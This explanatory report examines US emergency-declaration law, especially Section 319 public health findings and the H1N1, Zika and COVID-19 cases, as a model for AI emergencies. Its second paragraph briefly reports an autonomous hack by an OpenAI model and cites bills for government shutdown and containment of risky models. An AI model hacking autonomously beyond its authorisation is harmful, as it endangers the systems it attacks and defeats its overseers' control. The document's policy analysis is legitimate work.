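# US public health emergency findings as a model for AI emergencies

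## What an emergency finding does in American law

An emergency finding is an official's formal conclusion that certain facts exist, on which a legal power depends. Congress writes the power and its condition into a statute in advance, sometimes decades before the power is used. Once the official named in the statute concludes that the condition holds, the government may do things that would otherwise be unlawful. Public health law relies heavily on such findings. When the Secretary of Health and Human Services (the HHS Secretary, who heads the federal health department) determines that a public health emergency exists, the department can hire and spend more freely and relax some of its own rules. Related findings shield vaccine makers from lawsuits and let doctors use unapproved medicines.

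Lawmakers are now asking whether AI needs its own emergency finding. In June 2026, a federal order took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline. In July, an autonomous hack by an OpenAI model prompted a House bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security would give the shutdown order in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*). A Democratic lawmaker also hopes to add rules on containing models to a second bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

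### Condition, finding, power

Article II of the Constitution gives the President no general emergency power, so the executive branch must generally look to a statute (Elsea, Sykes and colleagues, 2020, *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act, and Public Health*, written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress). Presidents have nonetheless claimed inherent powers in a crisis, and the Supreme Court has given little guidance on them (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*; Goitein directs national security work at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute). Public health emergency findings avoid this uncertainty because Congress granted the power behind each of them by statute.

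At the hearing published as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023), Goitein gave the usual reason for a legislature to grant emergency powers in advance. Nobody can foresee an emergency well enough to write a law tailored to it, and Congress moves too slowly to write one once the emergency has come. So the President temporarily gets more power, until the crisis passes or Congress has had time to act. Satya Thallam, a policy advisor at the law firm Arnold & Porter, compared the standby powers to tools in a locked vault and the declaration to the key, which gives access to the tools but adds none. He also called a declaration, in a way, "a statement about the state of the world", and treated what officials do afterwards as a separate matter to be judged on its merits.

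Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the main law on public health emergencies, provides that if the Secretary "determines" that an emergency exists, the Secretary "may take such action as may be appropriate" (U.S. Code, *Public health emergencies*, 2011). Because of the word "may", a Secretary who makes the finding can still choose not to use most of the resulting powers.

A determination is a finding of fact, such as that a public health emergency exists. A declaration is a formal act that puts powers or protections into effect, and some health laws treat it as a further step with its own paperwork. Elsea and colleagues found no distinction between the two terms in the text of Section 319, and officials commonly speak of "declaring" a public health emergency when they mean the determination.

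A national emergency proclamation does not have to contain much. In September 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency because of the attacks on New York and the Pentagon and the threat of further attacks. His proclamation, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, listed the statutes he meant to use, all of them provisions on the armed forces and the Coast Guard. He cited no report and attached no evidence, and the law required neither. Because presidents renewed the emergency each year, it was still in force in May 2023.

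### Who decides, on what evidence, with what consequences

Every emergency finding raises three questions: who decides, on what evidence, and with what legal consequences. The President issued the 2001 proclamation based only on what the whole country had already seen, and it made a short list of military powers available. People who dispute an emergency often confuse these questions, but an official can have the authority to decide and still decide wrongly, or be right about the facts and then claim a power that the statute doesn't grant.

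The dispute over the 2019 emergency at the southern border was mainly about evidence. President Trump declared the emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused the money. Goitein objects that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low at the time, and that Trump himself said he "didn't need to do this". She also argues that none of the nine national emergencies he declared in the first eight months of his second term was a necessary response to a true emergency. But the statute he used gives critics few standards to judge his declarations against, because Congress never defined "national emergency" in it.

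The tariff litigation of 2025 and 2026 concerned the powers that an emergency declaration gives the President. Trump had declared emergencies over illicit drugs and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a President regulate or block foreign transactions to meet an unusual threat from abroad. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The government relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but the Court noted that the verb appears alongside eight others, such as "block", "compel" and "prohibit", none of which involves raising revenue. The government also argued that a President who may ban imports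 outright may take the milder step of taxing them. The Court disagreed because it saw a tax as different in kind from a ban. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought that tariffs fell within the plain meaning of "regulate" and that Congress in 1977 would have understood the word that way.

None of this depended on whether the trade deficit was an emergency. A declaration gives a President only the powers that Congress attached to it, so he can win the argument that an emergency exists and still lose the case. Goitein gives the example of Trump's 30-day control of the police in Washington, D.C. When it was about to run out in 2025, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep it. By her count, a national emergency makes 137 statutory provisions available, and none of them concerns the Washington police.

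### The three federal frameworks

Most federal emergencies that make the news come from one of three laws. A presidential declaration under the National Emergencies Act unlocks standby powers across the whole of federal law, from military call-ups to economic sanctions. A presidential declaration under the Stafford Act unlocks federal disaster aid for states, tribes and their residents. A determination by the HHS Secretary under Section 319 unlocks health funds, temporary staff and waivers of health program rules. Elsea and colleagues counted 117 provisions that a national emergency could activate in 2020, against 95 for the Stafford Act and 16 for Section 319. (Goitein's higher figure comes from a later count with different rules for inclusion.)

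Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to restrain presidents, after a special Senate committee found about 470 emergency provisions in law and four emergencies still in effect, the earliest from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the Act, the President must publish each declaration, send it to Congress and name the provisions he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the President's consent, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes of that type unconstitutional. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The Act has worked poorly. Of the 76 emergencies declared under it by May 2023, 41 were still active, the oldest a 1979 emergency concerning Iranian government property. Congress had ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, with President Biden's signature.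 For more than forty years, Congress also ignored its duty to review each emergency every six months.

The Stafford Act ordinarily requires far more evidence. *How a Disaster Gets Declared*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes the steps. Federal and state teams inspect the damage together. The governor then certifies that the disaster exceeds what the state and its localities can handle, reports what they have already spent or committed, and asks the President for a declaration. FEMA compares the estimated cost with the state's population, considers insurance and other recent disasters, and makes a recommendation. The President then decides at his sole discretion and is not bound by the figures.

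Under the Stafford Act, the President can make two kinds of declaration. He can declare an "emergency" whenever states need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe. An emergency declaration mainly funds urgent work such as clearing debris, and a governor can request one before a storm arrives. A "major disaster" declaration makes much larger programs available, including permanent rebuilding, but the President cannot issue one unless a governor or tribal leader asks. The statutory definition of a major disaster lists hurricanes, earthquakes, fires and floods but does not mention disease. Trump nevertheless approved major disaster declarations for COVID-19, apparently the first time a President had done so for a public health incident.

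Under Section 319, the HHS Secretary decides whether a public health emergency exists, after consulting public health officials as necessary. The Secretary doesn't need a governor's request or a damage estimate, and the President has no formal role.

A single crisis can involve all three laws, and some powers need two findings at once. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the HHS Secretary waive certain rules for Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. The Secretary can do this only while a public health emergency and a presidential emergency or disaster declaration are both in force. Secretary Alex Azar made the public health emergency finding for COVID-19 on January 31, 2020, but he could not issue the waivers until the President declared a national emergency six weeks later, on March 13.

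### The agencies

Two agencies within HHS do most of the technical work behind health findings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines, tests and devices may go on sale, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and investigates their causes. But the Secretary of HHS, a political appointee in the President's cabinet, determines whether there is a public health emergency, and may accept or reject the scientists' advice.

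The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS office for emergencies, publishes lists of the Secretary's powers that are a good guide to what each finding does. According to ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary*, a Section 319 finding does not by itself let the FDA authorize products for emergency use, nor does it protect anyone from lawsuits. Each requires a separate declaration. Some money is available before any emergency exists. The CDC's director can draw on a reserve fund for infectious disease if the Secretary determines that an emergency could be imminent and could affect national security or the health of Americans.

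The Department of Homeland Security, which is separate from HHS, includes FEMA and so handles the paperwork for Stafford Act disasters. HHS must keep it informed during a public health emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security also makes material threat determinations, which are findings that identify chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents dangerous enough to the population to affect national security.

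### Findings that enable and findings that restrain

An enabling finding releases money, suspends a rule or permits something that the law would otherwise forbid. A restraining finding lets the government stop people from doing something, order them to do something, or take control of their property. Both are called emergency powers, though they affect people very differently.

Section 319 almost entirely permits action rather than requiring it. ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration* lists consequences that include grants, contracts, quick hiring, extended reporting deadlines, looser telemedicine rules and adjusted drug payments. Elsea and colleagues found a few light duties in related statutes. For instance, makers of certain medical devices must warn HHS of interruptions in supply. Isolation and quarantine, the health power most people would think of first, does not depend on Section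 319, and ASPR lists it among the powers the Secretary holds without a declaration.

Most of the restraining powers fall under the National Emergencies Act. In a declared national emergency, the President can close radio stations or restrict crude oil exports, and the Secretary of Transportation can requisition ships owned by American citizens. IEEPA, on which the great majority of national emergencies rely, lets the President freeze assets, including those of Americans, without a judge's approval. Some of these provisions are so old that nobody knows quite how far they extend. One allows a President to take over or shut down facilities for wire communication. Presidents last used it in the Second World War, when that meant telephones and telegrams, and Goitein told the House subcommittee that it could arguably cover US internet traffic today.

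The distinction applies to individual powers, not whole statutes. One national emergency declaration can help a hospital get a Medicare waiver and also allow the President to silence a broadcaster. Enabling powers can also leave some people worse off. In a national emergency, the President may suspend the Davis-Bacon Act, which requires contractors on federal construction projects to pay the locally prevailing wage. This frees contractors from the rule at their workers' expense. A shield against lawsuits helps a vaccine maker but takes away an injured patient's claim. These powers still count as enabling because the government uses them to lift a rule or a liability, not to order anyone to do something.

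The two kinds of finding also produce different complaints. A governor whose request for disaster aid is denied wants a declaration, and FEMA allows 30 days to appeal with more evidence of need. A person whose bank account the Treasury has frozen wants the measure lifted, and cannot use the money during the dispute. Goitein's main proposal for fixing the National Emergencies Act is to end each declaration after 30 days unless Congress approves it. She told the subcommittee that this would probably not be enough for IEEPA sanctions, and that the Americans they affect also need due process protections.

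## Section 319: how the Health Secretary determines an emergency

The core of Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act is one paragraph, 42 U.S.C. 247d(a). The HHS Secretary must consult health officials and must notify Congress of a finding within 48 hours. The finding lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Congress set almost no other conditions and has not changed the paragraph since 2002.

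### The two grounds

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can find either that "a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency" or that such an emergency "otherwise exists". Congress gave significant outbreaks of infectious disease and bioterrorist attacks as examples of the second ground. Storm findings have to rest on the second ground because a storm is not a disease. An epidemic could fit either, and the Secretary doesn't have to choose between them.

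Section 319 does not define a public health emergency. Both grounds are therefore circular, because the Secretary may act on an emergency if the Secretary determines that there is one. Congress set no minimum number of deaths, infections or closed hospitals. The word "significant" comes closest to a threshold, but it applies only to outbreaks, which the section gives as an example. FEMA, by contrast, at least compares the cost of a disaster with the state's population before it advises the President.

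The wording also leaves unclear whether the emergency must already have begun. HHS concedes in ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* that the paragraph does not address a potential emergency, but argues that the Secretary may rely on conditions that exist before an outbreak or natural disaster, such as emergency needs before a hurricane makes landfall. Secretaries have acted on this reading. On August 30, 2019, Alex Azar determined that a public health emergency had existed in Florida since August 28 because of Hurricane Dorian. The storm then turned north and never made landfall in the state.

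A surprising example on ASPR's official list is the 56th presidential inauguration. The determination is dated January 16, 2009, four days before the ceremony, when the only basis for an emergency was the very large crowd expected.

Section 319's wording supports a reasonable argument against HHS's reading. Elsewhere in the section, Congress expressly covered threats that have not yet become emergencies. For instance, the Secretary may waive federal paperwork rules when a disease is "significantly likely to become" a public health emergency. The main paragraph does not include those words. However, HHS's reading allows relief from the rules before a hurricane arrives, when hospitals in its path need to move patients.

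### Consultation

The Secretary must make the finding "after consultation with such public health officials as may be necessary". In practice, the Secretary decides who is necessary. Congress did not name the CDC director or any other official, and it did not require those consulted to put their advice in writing or agree with the finding. Signed determinations repeat the phrase almost word for word without naming the officials, so outside readers cannot tell whom the Secretary consulted or how extensively.

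Congress requires much more paperwork to reassign health workers under Section 319(e) than to find an emergency, though reassignment is a far smaller power. A governor or tribal organization can ask to move state and local health workers paid through federal programs onto emergency work. Under the U.S. Code, the request must include an assurance that the rest of the public health workforce cannot handle the emergency adequately. It must also identify each program that would lose staff, and how many. The approval expires after 30 days unless the governor or tribal organization applies again with the same information. The reassignment power itself also has an expiry date, which Congress has extended nine times since 2019, most recently to December 31, 2026. The power to find an emergency has no expiry date and requires no such assurances.

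### Ninety days, renewal and notice

A determination ends when the Secretary declares the emergency over or when 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. Congress added the 90-day limit in June 2002, in a bioterrorism law that followed the anthrax letters of the previous autumn. The version it passed in November 2000 had no time limit and did not require the Secretary to notify Congress.

The Secretary may renew a determination "on the basis of the same or additional facts". A renewal therefore needs no new evidence, and Congress put no cap on the number of renewals. HHS's *Renewal of Determination that a Public Health Emergency Exists* (2024), which concerns the Hawaii wildfires, is one sentence long. Secretary Xavier Becerra cited the "continued consequences" of the fires, listed the dates of his earlier determination and renewals, and renewed the determination. He did not describe which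 consequences remained nine months after the fires.

From the dates in that document, HHS seems to have started the 90-day clock when the emergency began, although the statute starts it when the Secretary makes the determination. Becerra made the original determination on August 11, 2023, but the renewals took effect on November 6, February 4 and May 4, which are 90 days apart and count back to August 8, the day fire destroyed much of Lahaina. The earlier start shortened the first period by only three days, so nobody has much reason to object.

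The Secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of each determination or renewal. The notification does not have to include reasons, and Congress does not have to respond. Section 319(a) doesn't require the Secretary to publish the determination in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, although a later subsection requires a notice there when the Secretary extends a reporting deadline because of the emergency.

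Congress also gave itself no special procedure for ending a public health emergency, although it has one for national emergencies, so it would have to pass an ordinary law. A joint resolution ended the President's national emergency for COVID-19 on April 10, 2023, but the Secretary's determination stayed in effect until May 11, according to NAFSA, an association for international education that tracked both.

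### What the Secretary signs

Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. determined on October 13, 2026 that public health emergencies existed in Florida and Alabama because of Hurricane Isaias. President Trump had declared emergencies in both states four days earlier. Kennedy made his determination retroactive to October 6 in Florida and October 7 in Alabama. This lets waivers of Medicare and Medicaid rules apply from those dates, so a hospital that broke a billing or staffing rule in good faith during the storm can still get paid.

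ASPR's *HHS Declares Public Health Emergencies for Florida, Alabama following Hurricane Isaias* (2026) mostly describes the department's preparations. ASPR had placed regional staff in the area before landfall and sent teams to assess damage to health facilities. It had also given states data on how many Medicare patients in each area depended on electrical equipment or on services such as dialysis. The announcement includes no results from this work, such as the number of damaged hospitals, injured people or patients without power.

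The legal document behind such an announcement is even shorter. HHS uses a standard sentence for hurricanes, and its determination for Hurricane Debby in Florida is typical (HHS, 2024). In 72 words, signed on August 6, Becerra named the storm and the state, mentioned consultation "as necessary", cited Section 319, and determined that an emergency "exists and has existed since August 1, 2024". The only evidence in the document is the phrase "the consequences of Hurricane Debby". Azar, who served a president of the other party, used the same wording for Hurricane Dorian, apart from the names and dates (HHS, 2019).

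Secretary Azar's COVID-19 determination of January 31, 2020 was also a single sentence, with about as much evidence as the finding for one storm in one state. He gave confirmed cases of the new coronavirus as the reason, without saying how many, and found an emergency nationwide. Elsea and colleagues note that he dated it back to January 27.

HHS had case reports in 2020 and sent assessment teams in 2026. But Section 319 does not require a Secretary to explain in writing how such evidence supports the determination, and the standard form leaves no room to do so.

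### Storms, fires and diseases

ASPR publishes a list of determinations that begins with Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. As of August 7, 2026, it had 169 entries, of which 89 were first determinations and 80 were renewals.

| Cause | First determinations | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes, typhoons and tropical storms | 64 | 12 |
| Other storms and floods | 11 | 6 |
| Wildfires | 7 | 6 |
| Infectious diseases | 4 | 21 |
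| Opioid crisis | 1 | 35 |
| Earthquake | 1 | 0 |
| Presidential inauguration | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 89 | 80 |

These figures count documents rather than events. HHS often issues a separate determination for each state, so Katrina alone accounts for 12 entries, including ones for Utah and Colorado, which the hurricane never reached but which took in evacuees. The list also has gaps and mistakes. For example, it includes a renewal for Typhoon Yutu but no first determination, and it attributes one September 2005 entry to Hurricane Dean, a 2007 storm. The totals are approximate, but small errors would not change the overall pattern.

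Most determinations are routine and regional. Weather, fire and one earthquake account for 83 of the 89 first determinations. In 2024, the Secretary made nine, all for hurricanes. The infectious diseases on the list are H1N1 influenza, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox, and the Zika determination covered only Puerto Rico. The other three diseases and the opioid crisis are the only health threats that a Secretary has found to be nationwide emergencies since the list began.

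Diseases and opioids account for 5 first determinations but 56 of the 80 renewals. HHS has renewed determinations for only six tropical storms on the list, and the other storms' determinations ended within 90 days. Congress's time limit has therefore worked well for hurricanes, perhaps because their effects on hospitals usually fade by then, but it has done much less to limit nationwide emergencies. The Secretary first made the opioid determination in October 2017 and renewed it for the 35th time in June 2026.

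### The part states play

The Secretary can determine that an emergency exists without a governor's request. A state can ask for a determination, but the Secretary can refuse. HHS encourages state officials who think they need a determination to contact its regional emergency coordinator, though the law doesn't require this.

A state's own emergency declaration does not bind the Secretary either. ASTHO's *Public Health Service Act, Section 319* (2012), a fact sheet from the association of state and territorial health officials, explains that a state declaration neither adds to nor takes away from the Secretary's authority. The declaration, or a state's request for federal help, "may be relevant" when the Secretary considers whether an emergency exists. A state declaration is in effect one more piece of evidence, and the Secretary can decide how much it counts.

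States have more influence than this suggests, because Medicare and Medicaid waivers also depend on a presidential declaration, which for a storm normally follows a governor's request. For a storm like Isaias, the waivers are the main practical benefit of the Secretary's finding, so a state that never asked the President for a declaration would gain little from the finding. In a pandemic, however, the President can declare a national emergency without a request, as in 2020.

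### Whether courts can review a determination

No court appears to have decided whether a Secretary was right to find a public health emergency under Section 319. An annotated edition of the U.S. Code lists 19 court decisions as related to the section. Two date from the 1970s, when the same section number belonged to a law on migrant health centers. Eight are cases against nursing homes or care companies, most of them about liability for COVID-19 deaths and infections. Another, *Louisiana v. Biden*, concerned a vaccine mandate for federal contractors. In cases like these, the parties argued about something other than the emergency itself.

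In principle, a challenge might be possible. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies, lets a person harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or contrary to law. Section 319 doesn't rule out such a suit. A challenger could argue that Congress would have done so if it had wanted to, since it barred courts from reviewing the Secretary's declarations under the PREP Act, the law that shields makers of vaccines and other countermeasures from liability.

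The government would probably reply that the decision is "committed to agency discretion by law", an exception in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court applies this exception when a statute gives judges no meaningful standard for reviewing a decision. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), it held that judges could not use the Act to review the CIA director's power to dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it advisable. The government could make the same argument about Section 319, which does not define a public health emergency or set a threshold for one. But the Court has kept the exception narrow. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it reviewed a decision about the census even though the statute let the Secretary of Commerce conduct the census in such form "as he may determine". It sent the decision back because the Secretary's stated reason was not the real one.

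The census case suggests that a court could at least ask whether a Secretary had acted in good faith. It could also ask whether the Secretary had consulted anyone, since the law requires it. A judge would find it much harder to rule that an outbreak was too small to be an emergency, because Congress did not say how large it must be.

A challenger would also need to show that the determination itself caused an injury. Few people can, because the determination mainly releases money and relaxes rules. Someone who loses a lawsuit because of a liability shield, or whose hospital sends patients elsewhere under a waiver, would more naturally challenge the shield or the waiver. A determination for a hurricane will also usually have expired before a court can rule on it. Judges sometimes hear a case anyway if the challenger shows that the same dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon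 for review.

### The argument over discretion

HHS defends a flexible reading of Section 319 on practical grounds. ASPR says the Secretary can act before landfall or an outbreak, without waiting for a governor. A fixed threshold would make this harder. The United States had fewer than ten confirmed COVID-19 cases when Azar made his determination, and any rule based on the number of sick Americans would probably have stopped him. Goitein's point that legislators cannot foresee the next crisis also applies. Secretaries have used the same short paragraph of Section 319 for floods, a new coronavirus and drug overdoses.

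Most determinations also have low stakes, which supports HHS's position. The department can help states control disease, activate its disaster medical teams and send out supplies from the national stockpile without a determination. If a Secretary finds an emergency too readily before a hurricane, some hospitals usually get relief from rules they could have followed. Thallam's view that people should judge a declaration separately from what officials do afterwards fits these cases well.

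Section 319 is less suited to emergencies that last for years. American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, questioned the usefulness of such emergencies and asked when they should end, in a primer written while the COVID-19 and opioid determinations were both in force. Section 319 has no test for when an emergency is over, because Congress never defined the condition that begins one. A Secretary can renew a determination every 90 days on the same facts, and critics have no legal standard for showing that those facts no longer suffice.

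If Congress applied Goitein's proposed 30-day limit on national emergencies to Section 319, it would have to vote several times in a bad hurricane year to keep hospital waivers in place. Because the two kinds of emergency differ, it would make more sense to leave the first determination as it is and add requirements at renewal. For example, Congress could require the Secretary to publish reasons for a second or third renewal, or it could vote on any emergency that has lasted a year. Either change would affect few storms, and the Secretary could still act quickly at the start.

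Stricter renewal rules would not help when a Secretary fails to make a finding that is needed. Section 319 lets the Secretary determine that an emergency exists but never requires it, however many people are ill. Congress set no threshold for a finding, so a state or patient who thinks the Secretary has waited too long cannot point to one that was crossed.

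## H1N1, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox: disputes over when to declare

Secretaries declared emergencies for the four infectious diseases on ASPR's list at very different stages of the outbreaks. The COVID-19 declaration came when the country had seven known cases, and the Zika declaration came when Puerto Rico had more than 10,000.

Critics often compare the Secretary's timing with that of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from an expert committee. The declaration does not affect the Secretary's powers, and the Secretary can act before it, after it or not at all.

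| | H1N1 influenza | Zika (Puerto Rico) | COVID-19 | Mpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US case confirmed or announced | April 14, 2009 | December 31, 2015 | January 20, 2020 | May 18, 2022 |
| WHO declaration | April 25, 2009 | February 1, 2016 | January 30, 2020 | July 23, 2022 |
| Section 319 determination | April 26, 2009 | August 12, 2016 | January 31, 2020 | August 4, 2022 |
| Known cases that day | 20, then 40 by evening | 10,690 | 7 | More than 6,600 |
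| Known deaths that day | 0 | At least 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Days from first case to determination | 12 | 225 | 11 | 78 |
| Days from WHO declaration to determination | 1 | 193 | 1 | 12 |

The Zika column covers only Puerto Rico. Its first case is the first infection that the island's health department announced as locally acquired. Travelers had already brought the virus to the US mainland.

### H1N1: an emergency with 20 mild cases

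On April 14, 2009, CDC scientists found a swine influenza virus in a sample from a 10-year-old boy in San Diego County, who had already recovered. (A later CDC report, *Hospitalized Patients with Novel Influenza A (H1N1) Virus Infection* (2009), gives the date as April 15.) Three days later they found the same virus in a nine-year-old girl in the next county. *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infection in Two Children* (Ginsberg, Hopkins, Maroufi and colleagues, 2009) explained why these two mild illnesses were worrying. Neither child had been in contact with pigs, and investigators found no link between them. The virus also had a previously unrecorded combination of genes. It had probably spread from person to person, and much of the population might have no immunity to it.

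Acting Secretary Charles Johnson determined on April 26 that an emergency existed nationwide. By then CDC had confirmed 20 cases in five states. All were mild, and only one patient had been hospitalized. CDC's *Swine Flu Update* (2009) put the count at 40 by seven that evening. The new cases came from further testing of people linked to one high school in Queens, so the doubling mostly reflected where officials had tested. CIDRAP's *As US swine flu cases double, some travel to Mexico discouraged* (2009) reported that acting CDC director Richard Besser said the next day that his agency was paying less attention to the totals than to how the virus was spreading.

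The alarming evidence came from Mexico, where officials suspected swine flu in 81 deaths. They couldn't work out its fatality rate because nobody knew how many Mexicans had caught it. CIDRAP's *US swine flu cases rise as feds call health emergency* (2009) has the fullest account of what officials knew on the day of the declaration. Anne Schuchat of CDC thought it premature to conclude that the disease differed between Mexico and the United States. Some of the sick people in Mexico had turned out to have ordinary seasonal flu. She also said she feared there would be deaths in the United States.

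Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano, who announced the determination, played it down. CNN's *Swine Flu Outbreak Declared Public Health Emergency* (2009) reports that she said it "sounds more severe than really it is" and called it standard operating procedure. Democracy Now! quoted her comparing it to declaring an emergency for a hurricane that "may not actually hit". She described Section 319 fairly, but the message was hard to get across on the day that Besser, according to The Washington Times (2009), predicted more severe disease.

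Critics later accused officials, mainly at WHO, of overstating the threat of H1N1. WHO declared a pandemic on June 11, 2009, and governments bought large amounts of vaccine. A year later the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, accused WHO and national health authorities of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. It also objected that WHO had kept its advisers' names secret, so nobody could check their ties to drug companies. In 2011 a review committee appointed by WHO and chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it criticized WHO for defining pandemics in a confusing way and for not measuring severity consistently.

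The critics had a point about severity. By mid-May 2009, early US reports suggested that the disease might be about as severe as seasonal flu. CDC researchers later estimated that about 61 million Americans caught the virus in its first year and about 12,500 died (Shrestha and colleagues, 2011, *Estimating the Burden of 2009 Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) in the United States*). That death toll is within the normal range for a flu season. But nearly nine in ten of those who died were under 65, whereas seasonal flu mostly kills older people, so the pandemic took many more years of life than a typical flu season with the same number of deaths.

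None of this shows that Johnson was wrong to make his finding in April. It did not commit the government to buying vaccine, and it had an immediate use. According to the department's announcement, reprinted by the laboratory magazine CLP, it allowed the FDA to authorize tests and drugs for emergency use. Napolitano specifically mentioned treatment for very young children. The law at the time required the FDA to have a public health emergency finding that also concerned national security, which explains why Johnson's determination (HHS, 2009) describes a flu outbreak as potentially affecting national security.

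Napolitano also linked the determination to the release of a quarter of the 50 million antiviral courses in the national stockpile, though HHS can release stockpile supplies without a determination. The serious shortage came in the autumn, when manufacturers delivered much less vaccine than federal officials had predicted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 2011 that the shortfall had damaged the government's credibility. An earlier determination could not have prevented the shortfall, because the Secretary could have acted at most 12 days sooner, and Schuchat had said in April that a vaccine would take several months to develop and produce.

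President Obama declared a national emergency on October 24, six months after Johnson's determination (The White House, *Declaration of a National Emergency*, 2009). The government could not waive Medicare and Medicaid rules until then, and hospitals were already dealing with the autumn wave.

### Zika: seven months in Puerto Rico

Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that usually causes mild illness but can severely damage a fetus. In February 2016 WHO declared an emergency over clusters of birth defects and neurological disorders in places where Zika was spreading. On April 13 CDC concluded that the virus caused microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads. Secretary Sylvia Burwell determined that a public health emergency existed in Puerto Rico 121 days later.

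When HHS declared a Zika emergency in Puerto Rico in 2016, the island had reported infections in 1,035 pregnant women and identified more than 1,900 cases in the previous week, according to Medical Xpress' *US declares Zika public health emergency in Puerto Rico* (2016). The New York Times noted that WHO had acted more than six months earlier and thought it unclear whether the US declaration would have much effect, according to KFF Health News' summary, *U.S. Declares Public Health Emergency In Puerto Rico Over Zika*. In its announcement, published by Infection Control Today as *HHS Declares a Public Health Emergency in Puerto Rico* (2016), HHS said that Secretary Sylvia Burwell had acted at the request of Governor Alejandro García Padilla. She said the administration was committed to responding with the necessary urgency.

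The governor's request partly explains the timing but doesn't excuse the delay, because Burwell could have declared the emergency without it. However, one of the two powers she offered Puerto Rico, reassigning federally funded health workers, did require the governor's cooperation.

The other, more unusual power let Puerto Rico seek Department of Labor money to hire and train people for mosquito control and public education. The Congressional Research Service's *The Zika Outbreak Is Declared a Public Health Emergency in Puerto Rico* explains that the department can pay for unemployed people to do disaster work, usually after a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act. The President had made no such declaration for Zika, and Burwell's finding took its place.

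Of the four emergencies, Zika offers the strongest case for an earlier determination. Mosquito control in Puerto Rico had faltered, and the grants could pay for workers to do it. If Burwell had acted in April, those workers might have started before the summer surge that CDC director Thomas Frieden called an "explosion". It is uncertain how much they would have achieved. In July the governor rejected aerial spraying with the insecticide naled after public protests, and a federal emergency finding would not have allowed Burwell to overrule him.

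Larger sums for Zika depended on Congress. The administration had asked for $1.9 billion in February, but Congress had not approved the money by August. HHS had moved $670 million from other programs, and the Section 319 emergency fund had been empty since 2000. There was also no vaccine to release. A 2017 GAO review focused on problems with diagnostic tests and mosquito control.

Burwell limited the emergency to Puerto Rico. About 2,000 people on the mainland had caught the virus, but most were travelers, and only one Florida neighborhood had local spread. The evidence supported the limit, though it was reasonable to worry about Florida. If the virus had spread further there, she could have made another determination in a day.

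She and her successors were also slow to end the emergency. ASPR lists three renewals, the last on April 28, 2017, which kept the determination in force until late July. WHO had ended its emergency in November 2016.

### COVID-19: a prompt finding and a slow response

CDC confirmed the first US case of COVID-19 on January 20, 2020, in a man who had returned to Washington State from Wuhan, China. On January 26, Senator Chuck Schumer called on HHS to declare an emergency, which he said would release $85 million for the response. Two days later, Secretary Azar said he would use any authority he needed when the time was right.

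Azar could have opened that money, CDC's infectious disease reserve, without the determination, though Schumer was right that the government needed to move quickly.

WHO's expert committee split on January 23 over whether to declare an emergency, and WHO did not declare one until January 30. Azar declared a US public health emergency the next day. He said the risk to Americans remained low, which was accurate given the seven known cases but a poor guide to the following months. At the same briefing, officials announced that the United States would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Many critics objected to the travel ban, which went against WHO's advice, and paid little attention to the emergency finding.

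Later reviewers have found more fault with the response that followed the declarations than with their timing. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its member states' request, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency at least a week earlier. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many countries waited to see what would happen. *Getting Ahead of H5N1* (2024), from the policy institute RAND, similarly says that the US government's response was always behind the virus despite the declarations.

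In the United States, the most damaging delay was in testing. CDC sent test kits to state laboratories in early February, but many could not get them to work. In a 2023 report, the HHS inspector general blamed weak quality controls at CDC. For most of the month, CDC also recommended tests mainly for people who had traveled to China or been in contact with a known patient. Health departments were therefore unlikely to find the virus in people who had caught it locally.

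Azar had already made his finding when the kits failed. A finding on January 20 would have given the CDC another 11 days of flexible hiring and contracting, but a laboratory with poor controls could still have produced a faulty test. The FDA's emergency rules for tests, which came from a different finding, may even have slowed other laboratories down. An earlier finding would not have brought the Medicare waivers forward, because those also required an emergency declaration by the President.

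### Mpox: a determination at the peak

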